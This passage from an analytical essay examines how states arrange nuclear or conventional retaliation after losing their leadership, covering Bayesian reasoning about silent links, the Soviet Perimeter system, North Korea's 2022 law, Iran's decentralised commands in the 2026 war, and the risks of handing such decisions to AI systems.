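The weight a commander should give to silence can be worked out with Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence. Let *p* be the probability, before contact fails, that an enemy has destroyed the leadership, and let *f* be the chance that a fault cuts the link when the leadership is intact. Suppose that decapitation causes silence 90 per cent of the time. The probability of decapitation, given silence, is then

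0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

All the figures below are invented.

| Chance of decapitation before the silence | Chance that a fault causes silence | Chance of decapitation given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 15% |

On an ordinary day, when the prior probability that the leadership is gone is one in a million, a silent link is almost certainly due to a fault. Out of a billion such days, the leadership would be gone on 1,000, and the link would be silent on 900 of those. Faults would silence it on about a million other days.

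Over 10,000 days of severe crisis, each with a 1 in 100 chance of decapitation, the leadership would be gone on about 100 days and the link would be silent on about 90 of those. If faults are as rare as in peacetime, they would add only about 10 silent days, so silence would mean decapitation about nine times out of ten. This differs from the result for an ordinary day only because the prior probability of decapitation is higher.

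But communication links also fail more often in a crisis, because armies jam radios, operators overload lines, and submarines stay under water to avoid pursuit. If the fault rate rises to 5 per cent, faults cause 495 silent days while decapitation still causes 90, so the probability that silence means decapitation drops to about 15 per cent. A regional system that allowed for the greater danger of attack in a crisis, but still used the peacetime fault rate, would put that probability at 90 per cent.

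### Priors, sensors and waiting

To reason this way, a regional system would need calibrated priors, meaning that decapitation would have occurred in about 15 per cent of the cases where it put the chance at 15 per cent. Engineers can estimate the peacetime fault rate from experience. Ray records, for instance, that fishing trawlers cut the undersea cables serving the radars. They cannot estimate the chance of decapitation in the same way, because no nuclear-armed state has ever lost its central command to an attack. That estimate would have to come from human judgement or from a model trained on simulated wars, and there would be no real cases to test it against. It would also go out of date. A system that lost contact at the worst moment of a crisis might go on assuming that level of danger after the leaders had settled the dispute.

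Extra links and sensors help only if they fail independently. Suppose a region has two links to the capital, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing during a crisis, and decapitation silences both 90 per cent of the time. If the links are independent, faults will silence both only 0.25 per cent of the time. With a prior probability of decapitation of 1 per cent, the probability when both links are silent is then about 78 per cent. If both links run through one relay, a single fault can silence both, and the probability is still only 15 per cent. A system whose designers wrongly believed the links were separate, as the American engineers did in 1961, would calculate 78 per cent and be unable to detect the error.

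Warning systems can fail from a shared cause even when they don't share a wire. During a solar storm in 1967, air force space-weather officers were trying to convince their superiors that the Sun was to blame while Strategic Air Command was readying more aircraft for launch, the physicist Delores Knipp told CBS News. The best protection is to use sensors that detect different physical phenomena, so that an error in one is less likely to appear in the other. Warning satellites and ground radars detect different phenomena, according to a U.S. Senate report from about 1980. Adding more copies of one AI model to interpret the same data would help less.

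Checking for other evidence that an attack would produce also helps. Ray writes that when the Moon set off the Thule radar in 1960, air defence staff treated the warning as false because it included no predicted impact points. Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, reportedly checked for signs of nuclear explosions as well as lost contact.

Waiting separates many faults from attacks without any new equipment. In the crisis with the 5 per cent fault rate, a system that acted at once would be wrong on 495 of the 585 silent days. If technicians repaired nine faults in ten within an hour, about 50 faults would remain alongside the 90 decapitations, so a system that acted then would still be wrong more than a third of the time. If it also required a report of a nuclear explosion, from a sensor with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand and no connection to the broken link, nearly all the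 remaining mistakes would disappear.

A commander can safely wait only if his weapons will survive the delay. Power gained time by moving bombers he could call back. Savitsky was running out of air and battery power, but he could surface, which gave away his position and let his officers see what the Americans were doing. A regional system in charge of vulnerable missiles might have neither option, and every minute of waiting would add to the risk of losing them. Giving it weapons that could survive an attack would remove much of the pressure to launch quickly. Its orders would also have to let it wait indefinitely, because a timer that released the weapons after an hour of silence would release them during any communications fault that took longer than an hour to repair.

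## Retaliation prepared to run without leaders in the Soviet Union and North Korea

Perimeter was a Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its designers treated lost contact with the leaders as evidence of such an attack, but also relied on other evidence. North Korea has promised similar retaliation in law since 2022, though there is no public evidence that it has built a system to carry it out. Both arrangements are fail-deadly, meaning that losing contact with leaders leads to a launch rather than inaction.

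### Why the Soviet Union built Perimeter

General Varfolomei Korobushin was responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes dozens of interviews, among them one he gave in December 1992 to a team working for the Pentagon. Korobushin said that until the mid-1980s he had firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first, so his main objective was to launch Soviet missiles as soon as an attack was detected. Radar could confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed, and an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. He thought this left enough time to launch even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide.

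The plan depended on the leaders living long enough to decide. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, says that the Soviet Union worried much more than the United States about decapitation. The worry grew when American Pershing II missiles arrived in Europe in the 1980s. Vitalii Kataev, a defence official in the Communist Party's Central Committee, joined Korobushin's interview. He said the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

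American presidents dealt with the same danger by giving generals advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Blair (2014), a former American missile launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, writes that Soviet leaders would not do this because it conflicted with a political culture built on central control. Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and automated much of the retaliation. Brown and Lewis, who draw on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, date the approval of Perimeter to 1974 and its deployment to 1985. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, was assigned to perfect what West Hawaii Today (2012) calls a troubled, partially automatic system. He later became the main Russian source on how it worked.

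### From the General Staff to the missiles

Perimeter could not launch anything on an ordinary day. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described the system from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest military body, would send a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station. The message contained part of the codes that normally stopped lower commands from launching on their own. By sending it, the General Staff handed over both the authority and the ability to launch before any attack.

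*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), by a journalist who interviewed Yarynich, describes the system's operation as a chain of if/then tests. Once a high official had switched it on, the system monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the General Staff's war room. *Dead Hand System*, a page on the hobbyist wiki HFUnderground, gives the rest of the sequence. If a link still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, because somebody was presumably alive to order a counterattack. If no link worked, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

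Perimeter's three conditions were activation, a nuclear explosion and lost contact. A broken relay like the one that alarmed Omaha in 1961 would have met only the last. But a single warhead exploding near Moscow could have met the last two at once, by shaking the sensors and cutting the links. None of the conditions depended on who had fired the warhead or whether they had meant to.

The system sent the launch order through command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. During a flight of about half an hour, they would broadcast the order to the missiles below. In Blair's account, the signal would launch the missiles directly, without any action by the local crews, so the crews would have no chance to refuse.

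Soviet forces tested the chain on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing remarkable. The first was a command rocket, which sent a launch order to the second, an intercontinental missile that flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that an activation message from the General Staff could lead to a missile launch through the chain. It is much weaker evidence of how the officers in the bunker would act in a real attack, because they knew they were taking part in an exercise.

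### Whether a person had to decide

Accounts of Perimeter disagree about whether the order to launch needed a human act after the leaders had switched the system on.

| Source | Role of people after activation |
|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | None: sensors trigger the command rockets and nobody has to push a button |
| Kataev, 1990s | None: once leaders lift a block, sensors trigger the rockets |
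| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | None in his design, but the Soviet Union never put that design into service |
| Blair, 1993 | A small team carries out mechanical steps and the rest is automatic |
| Thompson, 2009 | Whoever is on duty in the bunker decides |

Kataev's version comes from a summary of his interview in the blog post *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010). Surikov, who had spent more than 30 years building and testing missile systems, told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed a fully automatic trigger. He said his institute's director and the party secretary in charge of military industry had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. Nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had told the same interviewers that the automatic system was in place.

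Surikov is probably the better witness, because he was admitting that his superiors had rejected his own work, whereas Korobushin brought up the system to show that an American plan to target the Soviet leadership "would have been futile". Kataev's support for Korobushin is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two men had discussed the matter with the interviewer in Kataev's office. A speaker quoted by Daily Kos (2009) agrees with Surikov that the Soviet Union drew up plans for full automation and gave them up as too risky. The simplest reading is that the bunker and the command rockets went into service but the automatic trigger did not. Since people have used the name "Dead Hand" for both the trigger and the whole system, some witnesses may have been describing different things.

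It is still unclear how much the officers in the bunker decided. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that three of them were on duty. They were humans in the loop under the usual definition, because launching the weapons required a human act. That definition is met even if the act is only turning a key at the end of a checklist, and Blair's phrase "certain mechanical procedures" suggests little more than that. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done alone in the bunker, with the sensors tripped and his country apparently destroyed, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

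The decision to switch the system on may have mattered more than anything that happened in the bunker. When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set the system off, he replied that it was not on and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis. Kataev then said his department had regarded all of the early 1980s as a crisis, "a pre-wartime period", and had kept someone on duty overnight. Perimeter was not yet in service, but if it had been, officials who thought that way might have left it on for months.

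### Perimeter today

Two Russian officers have given contradictory accounts of what became of Perimeter. The blog post *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* reports that General Viktor Yesin said in November 2018 that the system was working and had even been improved. An earlier post that appears alongside it reports Colonel Mikhail Timoshenko's claim that Russia took Perimeter off combat duty in June 1995, under pressure from its American "friends". Yesin's account deserves more weight because he was running the main staff of the missile forces in 1995 and would have known. Both could be right if Russia retired the original command rockets and later replaced them. In 2009, a speaker in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* said the system was still in place but on lower alert.

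Russia probably has some version of Perimeter that involves people at some stage. Nobody has published good evidence about what those people now do or whether any of the system's software uses modern AI.

### North Korea's law of September 2022

On 8 September 2022 North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, passed a law on the use of nuclear weapons. It places the nuclear forces under the sole command of the head of state, Kim Jong Un. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the system that commands those weapons, the law requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", in the state news agency's English version, following a plan decided in advance. The targets include the place the attack came from and the enemy's command.

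The previous law, from 2013, had allowed nuclear use only on the final order of the supreme commander, so nobody could lawfully have retaliated if an enemy had killed Kim. The new clause addressed a threat that Kim had good reason to take seriously, since South Korea had a declared plan to strike the North's leadership in a war.

"Automatically" could mean at least three things:

- **A machine launches.** Sensors and software start the strike, as in Surikov's rejected design. This would need dependable warning sensors and links that survive an attack, and nobody has shown that North Korea has them.
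- **Officers launch without a further order.** Commanders hold a plan and carry it out once the condition is met. This is delegation, and it needs no special technology.
- **The strike is compulsory.** The word tells the officers that they have no discretion, whatever equipment they use. Eisenhower's instructions permitted his commanders to retaliate, while the North Korean law orders it.

If Kim has prepared anything, the second and third readings are the most likely, and both could be true. A fourth possibility is that the clause is only a threat, which requires no preparation and may work as long as Seoul and Washington cannot rule out that it is real. Delegation is especially risky for a dictator, because an officer who can launch when Kim is dead could use that power against him while he is alive. Kim could reduce that risk by giving out the means to launch only in a crisis, as the Soviet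 General Staff planned to do.

The North Korean law sets a much looser condition than Perimeter does, because it requires neither a nuclear explosion nor Kim's death. A conventional missile strike on a command post or a cyberattack that cut its communications might count as endangering the command system. Other clauses allow nuclear use when the leadership judges that an attack on it is imminent. The law does not specify who decides that command is in danger if Kim cannot be reached, or what would end the strikes once they began.

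In September 2023 North Korea's assembly wrote the build-up of nuclear weapons into the constitution. The amendment made the policy harder to abandon, but the clause on automatic strikes remained only in the 2022 law.

### The case for automatic retaliation

Supporters of these systems argue that they make nuclear war less likely. The argument has five premises:

1. A state will strike first only if it expects to suffer less retaliation by doing so.
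2. Killing the enemy's leaders reduces retaliation only if the enemy's forces need an order from them.
3. A force that can retaliate without that order takes away most of the gain from killing them.
4. The would-be attacker knows this.
5. Leaders who trust the system can wait out a doubtful warning, since their deaths would not prevent retaliation.

An example with invented figures illustrates the third premise. Suppose an attack has a chance *d* of killing the leaders, and the chance of retaliation is *r* if they live and *s* if they die. Aiming at the leaders then lowers the chance of retaliation by *d*(*r* − *s*). If *d* is 80 per cent, *r* is 90 per cent and *s* is 20 per cent, the chance of retaliation falls from 90 to 34 per cent. If an automatic system raised *s* to 85 per cent, the chance would fall only to 86 per cent, and the attacker would have little reason to aim at the leaders.

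Wu (2026), in *When Decapitation No Longer Matters*, calls this condition "decapitation irrelevance" and makes the most ambitious version of the argument. Wu claims that attacks on bases, power stations and communications also lose their purpose, because they were meant to affect somebody's decision to retaliate. In Wu's account, AI only carries out what people decided earlier. Wu concedes that an attacker who could destroy the whole retaliatory system, and be sure of having done so, would still gain by striking first, but thinks an attacker could almost never be sure. The article is theoretical and does not test these claims against cases.

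Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin reached a similar conclusion in 2019 from a more practical worry, that faster and stealthier weapons could leave an American president too little time to decide. They proposed an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" using responses chosen in advance. Unlike Wu's executor, it would also judge whether an attack was under way.

Yarynich's case depends more on the fifth premise. He told Thompson that Perimeter was "very, very nice" because it took sole responsibility away from politicians and the military. A leader facing an unclear warning could switch the system on and wait, since nothing would happen if the warning was false and retaliation would still follow if it was real. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's conclusion that the Soviets built the system partly "to deter themselves".

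### Where the argument is weak

Premise four was false for the Soviet Union, which kept Perimeter secret until after its own collapse. When Blair revealed it in 1993, The Independent reported that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but not impossible. ABC News reports that when Thompson described the system years later to James Woolsey, who had been running the CIA in 1993, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Perimeter could hardly have deterred the United States when the head of the CIA did not believe in it. The speaker quoted by Daily Kos makes the same criticism and calls the secrecy a dangerous mistake.

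Secrecy does not weaken Yarynich's argument in the same way, because the argument depends only on Soviet leaders knowing about the system and trusting it. But there is little sign that the system made them more willing to wait before launching. Blair writes that the Soviet Union also adopted a policy of launching on warning. Surikov said that the basic Soviet plan was to strike first, because the best-informed leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and then respond. Korobushin denied that anyone on the Soviet side would have struck first, but he too had designed his controls for a quick launch. Even Yesin, while praising Perimeter in 2018, said that Russia would have to plan for pre-emption if American missiles returned to Europe, because few Russian missiles would be left to fire by the time Perimeter ordered retaliation.

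False triggers are a separate problem. Wu answers that designers of a system that is hard to stop will set strict conditions for starting it. The Soviet designers did, on most accounts, but North Korea's legislators chose a vague condition, perhaps because a vague threat frightens more people. However strict the condition, somebody or something has to judge whether it has been met, a task that Wu's distinction between deciding and executing leaves out. A government can decide in peacetime that a nuclear attack deserves retaliation, but it can't decide in advance whether a particular flash on a sensor will be a nuclear attack. The false alarms that Nathan Orlando cites against automatic retaliation were errors in this judgment.

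The risk of a wrongful launch has to be weighed against the chance that the system prevents an attack. If a state faces a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack meant to decapitate it, and an automatic system would halve that chance, the system prevents one such attack every 2,000 years on average. It makes nuclear war less likely only if it causes fewer than one wrongful launch in 2,000 years. Nobody could demonstrate that from a few decades of service, and the estimate of attacks prevented would be just as hard to check. Keeping the system switched off outside crises leaves fewer days on which it can go wrong, but it would then be off during a surprise attack on a quiet day.

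The General Staff could prevent Perimeter from launching while its link to the system worked, but Blair's account describes no way to cancel the order once the command rockets had flown. Korobushin said that these rockets would launch every missile the country had left, and that Soviet planners never considered selective strikes. A surviving minister who regained communications an hour later would therefore have had no missiles to hold back in exchange for the Americans sparing the remaining cities.

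Wu accepts this loss and even counts it as an advantage, because an enemy cannot frighten leaders into interrupting retaliation that they have no power to interrupt, so threats made at the height of a crisis become pointless. That argument is fair when the enemy is bluffing, but it doesn't help when the first explosion was an accident, or when both sides have begun to fight and want to stop. Wu also admits that cut communications could impair a state's awareness of events and its management of what follows a strike, which are the things a government most needs when it is trying to end a war.

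Slower retaliation could also achieve what Yarynich wanted. A commission of the disarmament group Global Zero estimated in 2012 that an American president would have at most twelve minutes to decide on a response. Brown and Lewis, who quote that figure, propose that the president order forces to plan for retaliation days after an attack. Some weapons, such as those on submarines, would stay ready, mainly to give the president time to establish who attacked and how heavily. This only partly solves the problem of decapitation, since someone must still be alive to give the order days later. But a president who plans to wait has less need for a machine that can act on the president's behalf within minutes.

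### AI in the bunker, and several bunkers

If an AI system replaced Perimeter's duty officers, the state would be more certain that the last step would be carried out. Yarynich did not know what he would do, and an enemy could not know either. That doubt is a safeguard if the signals in front of the officer are false, but a defect if they are true. An AI system could also improve on the old sensors by comparing the pattern of explosions with that of a deliberate attack, or by considering whether a lone warhead was more likely an accident. Its builders would have to let it decide not to fire, and the more freely it could do so, the less certain retaliation would be.

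Removing the leaders' decision to switch the system on might be a bigger change than replacing the officers in the bunker. Perimeter's best-attested safeguard was that leaders had to activate it, and in a slowly building crisis they could take hours or days to do so. Lowther and McGiffin want automation because an attack might arrive within minutes. A system designed for that danger would have to stay on all the time or switch itself on. Either way, it would lose the safeguard that made Perimeter tolerable, and replacing the officers would then remove the last human act between a sensor and a launch.

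Having several regional copies would raise the chance of a wrongful launch, as having several human commands does. If each copy could launch the whole force rather than only the missiles in its area, one faulty copy could start a full-scale war. Using the invented figures above, five independent copies would each have to go wrong less than about once in 10,000 years to keep the combined rate below once in 2,000 years.

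Perimeter's test of whether the General Staff is alive would also give different results in different places. Suppose one nuclear explosion cuts the capital's link to the southern region but not to the northern one. The northern system still receives signals from the General Staff, so it waits and then shuts down. The southern system detects the same explosion, receives no signals, and launches. The General Staff is alive and may have decided that the explosion was an accident, but it cannot tell the south.

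Regional copies also stop being independent once one of them fires. If the southern system launches by mistake, the enemy will probably retaliate, hitting the other regions too. Sensors there will then detect real explosions, and the links to the capital may really be cut. With their launch conditions met, the remaining systems would launch as well.

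## Iran's provincial commands after the leadership was killed in 2026

Iran, like the Soviet Union and North Korea, had a plan for retaliating without its leaders, but of the three only Iran has had to use it. On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli air strikes killed its supreme leader and several top commanders, and its forces fought on under standing instructions. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and accounts of the fighting describe human officers deciding where to aim conventional missiles and drones.

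### A doctrine written for an invasion

Iran calls the plan "mosaic defence". The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects the regime and controls its ballistic missiles, developed it in the mid-2000s after watching the American invasion of Iraq. Iraqi units needed approval from above for even basic movements, so many stopped functioning once the Americans cut off their leaders. According to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*, Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Guards from 2007 to 2019, divided their command into 31 cells that could each keep fighting if the others were lost.

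Each of Iran's 31 provinces has its own Guards headquarters and chain of command, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*, which dates the reorganisation to about 2009. Iran was using an existing structure in the new war, although Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026) describes it as a response to that war.

Accounts differ on how much power the provincial commanders held. Business Today, relying on Iranian statements and regional analysts, writes that they could launch missiles, send out drones and harass ships without asking Tehran. Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist at the Washington Institute, told RFE/RL that a provincial command could make its own decisions when cut off from the capital, but that the purpose was to help local Guards and their volunteer militia, the Basij, resist an invading army. An officer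 needs to know much more about foreign policy to fire at a port in another country than to ambush a tank column in his own province. It is also unclear how many provincial commanders had weapons that could cross the Gulf. The Guards also have national naval and air branches, which may have carried out some of the strikes attributed to the mosaic.

Iranian state media had described the doctrine, so the United States and Israel had good reason to expect that Iran would retaliate even if they killed its leaders. They killed the leaders anyway, which is weak evidence against Wu's claim that an attacker has no reason to aim at leaders whose forces can retaliate without them. The evidence is weak because both governments evidently thought they could bear conventional retaliation, and they may have wanted the leaders dead for other reasons.

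### From 28 February to 7 March

The first day's strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the defence minister, the armed forces' chief of staff and Mohammad Pakpour, the commander of the Guards. Iran began attacking the United Arab Emirates shortly before one o'clock that afternoon, and within hours it had also attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in an interview quoted by Business Today that Iran had needed less than 12 hours to start retaliating after losing commanders in 2025, and that this time it had been "even faster".

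The Guards probably moved quickly because they had prepared. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just seized wartime control*, Reuters reported that the Guards had lined up successors three ranks deep for key posts and that mid-ranking officers had gained more authority, possibly including authority to attack neighbouring states.

On 1 March two drones attacked the port of Duqm in Oman. One hit a mobile housing unit and injured a foreign worker, and debris from the other fell near fuel tanks, according to Times of Oman's *Drone strike at Duqm Port injures worker* (2026). Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, lists Iran's military as the suspected attacker. Oman was an unlikely target because it had been the main mediator between Iran and the United States (Argus Media, *Oman reports first drone attack amid regional tensions*, 2026) and had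 hosted their latest talks on 26 February, two days before the war, though American forces also use the port.

In an interview with Al Jazeera, Araghchi said of the strike, "What happened in Oman was not our choice", according to Mishra's Hindustan Times report, *‘Not our choice’*. He said Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given to them in advance. He did not apologise for the strikes on other Gulf states, and said their governments should press Iran's enemies to end the war. Iran's General Staff also said it had not ordered an attack on Oman.

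Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian missile on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones to attack an airport on 5 March. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both claims.

By then a three-man interim council had taken over the supreme leader's duties. On 7 March one of its members, President Masoud Pezeshkian, apologised to Iran's neighbours and announced that the council had told the armed forces to stop attacking them unless attacks on Iran came from their territory. He said the forces had been operating under a kind of "fire at will" authority, as Tag (2026) reports in Egyptian Streets. Tag calls the earlier strikes unauthorised, but if Pezeshkian's description was accurate, officers had the authority to fire, and the problem was how much the leaders had permitted.

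Hours before Pezeshkian's apology, missiles and drones disrupted Dubai's airport, targeted a large Saudi oil facility and sent people in Bahrain running for cover, according to OPB's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026). The strikes continued after the apology. The next day Pezeshkian said that the enemy had "misinterpreted" his remarks and that Iran had to respond to attacks.

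### Loss of control or a convenient denial

Araghchi may have been telling the truth about Duqm, or he may have been trying to keep Oman as a mediator after Iran deliberately attacked a port that American forces use.

The Middle East Forum's opinion article *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* argues that the excuse was false. It notes that Iran attacked several Gulf states within hours, which looks more like a plan than confusion, and that Tehran had threatened before the war to make any conflict regional. Both points are fair, but they show only that someone had planned the strikes. Officers following a plan they received in advance would have produced the same pattern without new orders, and that is roughly what Araghchi said they were doing.

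Araghchi's own words cast more doubt on his account. He said in the same interview that the leaders had "already told" the armed forces to be careful about their targets, so some units could evidently receive messages from Tehran. On 20 March the new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, denied in a written statement that Iran or its allies had carried out the drone attacks in Oman, and blamed Israel. If he meant to include Duqm, he contradicted Araghchi, who had treated the strike there as the work of Iranian units. During renewed fighting that summer, the Guards claimed to have destroyed facilities at Duqm that supplied American aircraft carriers. Iran may have had less reason to spare Oman by then, but the claim makes it more likely that the port was already on a list of targets in March.

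What Iranian forces did after later messages from their leaders is a better guide to how much control the leaders had.

| Date | Message or action from the leadership | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Araghchi says the leaders have told the forces to be careful about targets | Turkey and Azerbaijan report Iranian attacks on 4 and 5 March |
| 6–7 March | The council orders an end to attacks on neighbours, with an exception | Attacks on Gulf states continue |
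| 8 April | A statement in Mojtaba Khamenei's name tells the forces to stop firing for now | Attacks on Gulf states that day, but no new ones reported the next |
| 11 July | Araghchi holds talks in Oman | Reports of Iranian strikes on Oman within a day |

The March order had a very wide exception, so what looks like clear disobedience may not have been. Fortune (2026) notes that the American strikes did not come from the Gulf governments that Iran was attacking. But several of those governments hosted American bases, and an officer who counted the bases as a source of attacks could conclude that the order still allowed him to fire. Pezeshkian's remarks the next day would have encouraged that reading.

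Officers may also have understood the order but refused to obey it because it came from the council. According to Fortune, the Guards had answered only to Khamenei, and after his death they appeared to be picking their own targets. President Pezeshkian, who had never commanded them, was now passing on the council's order. If they ignored it, he and Araghchi could have been honest about their lack of control while senior Guards officers knew exactly what their units were doing.

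Times of Oman's *Drone attack targets Port of Salalah, expat worker injured* (2026) reports an attack on another Omani port on 28 March, three weeks after the council's order. It does not identify the attacker, and Iran had already denied responsibility for earlier drone attacks in Oman, so the attack is weaker evidence of disobedience than the strikes on the Gulf states.

The response to the ceasefire of 8 April was very different. Drones and missiles continued to reach the Gulf states that day, which Iranian state television called retaliation for the bombing of Iranian oil facilities, but reports on 9 April recorded no new attacks there. By that date the United Arab Emirates had intercepted 2,819 missiles and drones, an average of about 69 a day. Over the next month it intercepted 26 more, or fewer than one a day. Pakistani sources said Iran had been about to retaliate on the first night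 for Israeli attacks in Lebanon when Pakistani diplomats persuaded it to hold back. If so, somebody in Tehran could make that decision for the whole force.

Both sides broke the ceasefire many times, and attacks on merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz continued during the spring. This is poor evidence that units disobeyed orders, because Iran's leaders wanted to restrict traffic through the strait. The April record shows that the leaders had regained much of their control by then, but it cannot show how much they had on 1 March.

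The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. Three days later Araghchi met Omani officials in Muscat, and reports of Iranian strikes on Oman followed within another day. In the Gulf News article *Iran's chain-of-command in chaos*, Hilotin (2026) asked whether the same people were directing the diplomacy and the strikes. Hilotin attributes such contradictions to a system in which elected officials, the supreme leader and the Guards share authority, and the Guards have long acted more aggressively than the diplomats. The Guards had four months to repair their communications, so lost contact is an unlikely explanation. But the article has no evidence from inside the command, and Iran's leaders may have wanted to negotiate and fight at the same time.

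In August Mojtaba Khamenei made a series of senior appointments. Sharifi, in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, counts six military posts filled in 48 hours and interprets the appointments as an effort to close the gaps left by the war. Behrang (2026), in the opinion article *Iran’s new command structure is built for the long haul*, notes that some of the decrees formalised arrangements that had existed for months. Ahmad Vahidi had appeared in public as commander of the Guards, and Ali Azmaei as commander of their navy, before their formal appointments.

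State media changed their emphasis over the summer. In June Press TV's *Architecture of endurance* (2026) listed decentralised command among the strengths of Iranian doctrine, but in August Press TV's *Iran's new military command and strategic shift toward offensive deterrence* (2026) said that the new appointments emphasised "unified command". Iran's leaders may have decided that the drawbacks of dispersed command had come to outweigh its benefits, though two propaganda articles are weak evidence.

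It is also unclear how much control the new supreme leader has over his commanders. Sleiman (2026), in *The Militant Republic of Iran*, reports that Vahidi, Jafari and others pressured the clerics who chose Mojtaba Khamenei, and threatened some of them and their families. Al-Monitor's *'More confrontational'* (2026) notes that Khamenei had still not appeared in public by August and that his influence was unclear. A leader who owes his position to his generals may struggle to make them stop a war they want to continue, even if he signs their appointments.

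An Iranian unit most likely attacked Duqm under instructions that allowed the target, without anyone in Tehran choosing it that day. The instructions were broad enough for units to act without Tehran, but they did not rule out attacks on Oman, which was mediating that week. If so, Araghchi's denial was largely true as well as convenient. From the second week of the war onwards, divided authority in Tehran probably explains more than broken communications do.

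### Rate of fire, choice of targets and response to orders to stop

Iran's heavy fire early in the war was weak evidence that its command system still worked, though some observers took it as a sign that it did. Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told RFE/RL that the barrages implied the system was working, "at least for now". Officers with missiles and standing permission to fire can continue when nobody is directing them, so a high rate of fire shows mainly that units and weapons have survived. A falling rate would be just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the leaders had ordered restraint or that bombing had destroyed the launchers.

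Iran's rate of fire held up well at first, but that does not guarantee that its strikes were as effective. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center said that scattered units would be harder to destroy but would "be less impactful because they won't achieve critical mass". Units have to coordinate to overwhelm an air defence, because several must fire at the same moment.

Iran's targeting seems to have worsened within a day. Iranian weapons hit Oman, Turkey and Azerbaijan, as well as hotels and shopping malls in the Gulf. Analysts who spoke to RFE/RL thought the strikes on hotels and malls might reflect poor coordination or navigation errors. It is hard to say how much the targeting worsened without knowing which targets the leaders wanted to hit. The attack on Duqm does not show that discipline had collapsed, because one command could have carried it out while the other 30 behaved as Tehran wished.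 If each of the 31 commands had a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) in a given week of attacking a country Iran's leaders wanted to spare, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent.

Iran's allies show how differently groups can act on the same general guidance. A source close to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, told The National that the allied groups had a "shared understanding" but no joint command room. In the first week Hezbollah fought a full-scale war against Israel, factions in Iraq claimed some attacks, and the Houthis in Yemen stayed out. These are separate organisations with their own interests, so they would probably differ more than the Guards' provincial commands.

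Iran's response to orders to stop was worst in March and had largely recovered by April. The April order had no exception for strikes on neighbours and came in the name of a supreme leader. The United States had also agreed to stop, and the Guards had had a month to restore communications. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, but the record does not show which did, and better radios would have helped only with communications.

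Some weapons could not respond to orders. Iran reportedly lost track of mines it had laid in the Strait of Hormuz, so it could not fully reopen the strait when it had agreed to.

### What does not carry over to nuclear weapons or to AI

Iran could survive its units' mistakes. The drones at Duqm injured one worker, and Oman was still talking to Iran months later. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates reported 63 drone attacks between them on the first day of the April ceasefire, but the truce continued. With nuclear weapons, a single mistaken strike could end any chance of mediation, and a force that took a day to stop might already have fired everything it had. Iran's leaders also had almost six weeks before the ceasefire to see what their units were hitting and issue new orders, whereas a nuclear war might leave no time to correct the first orders.

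Much of the Iranian state survived too. The president and foreign minister were alive, a council met within a week, and state television could still announce a ceasefire. A nuclear attack on the capital would probably destroy much of this. Iran is therefore evidence about a central command that was badly damaged and then recovered, and is little help in predicting what regional commands would do if no successor ever appeared.

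Some of Iran's trouble came from the Guards themselves, who had their own interests and a long habit of ignoring elected politicians. A regional AI system need not have either, but its builders would still have to specify whose orders it should accept after the leader's death, which Iran's officers seem to have decided for themselves. The officers could also watch news of a ceasefire on television and judge whether it was real, while an AI system that treated a broadcast as an order would be easy to deceive.

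Thirty-one officers can also interpret the same vague instruction differently, which may have limited the damage in Oman. Copies of one AI model would probably all interpret it the same way, so a single misreading could have led every copy within range to attack Duqm.

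## Stopping distant forces in Japan's surrender of August 1945

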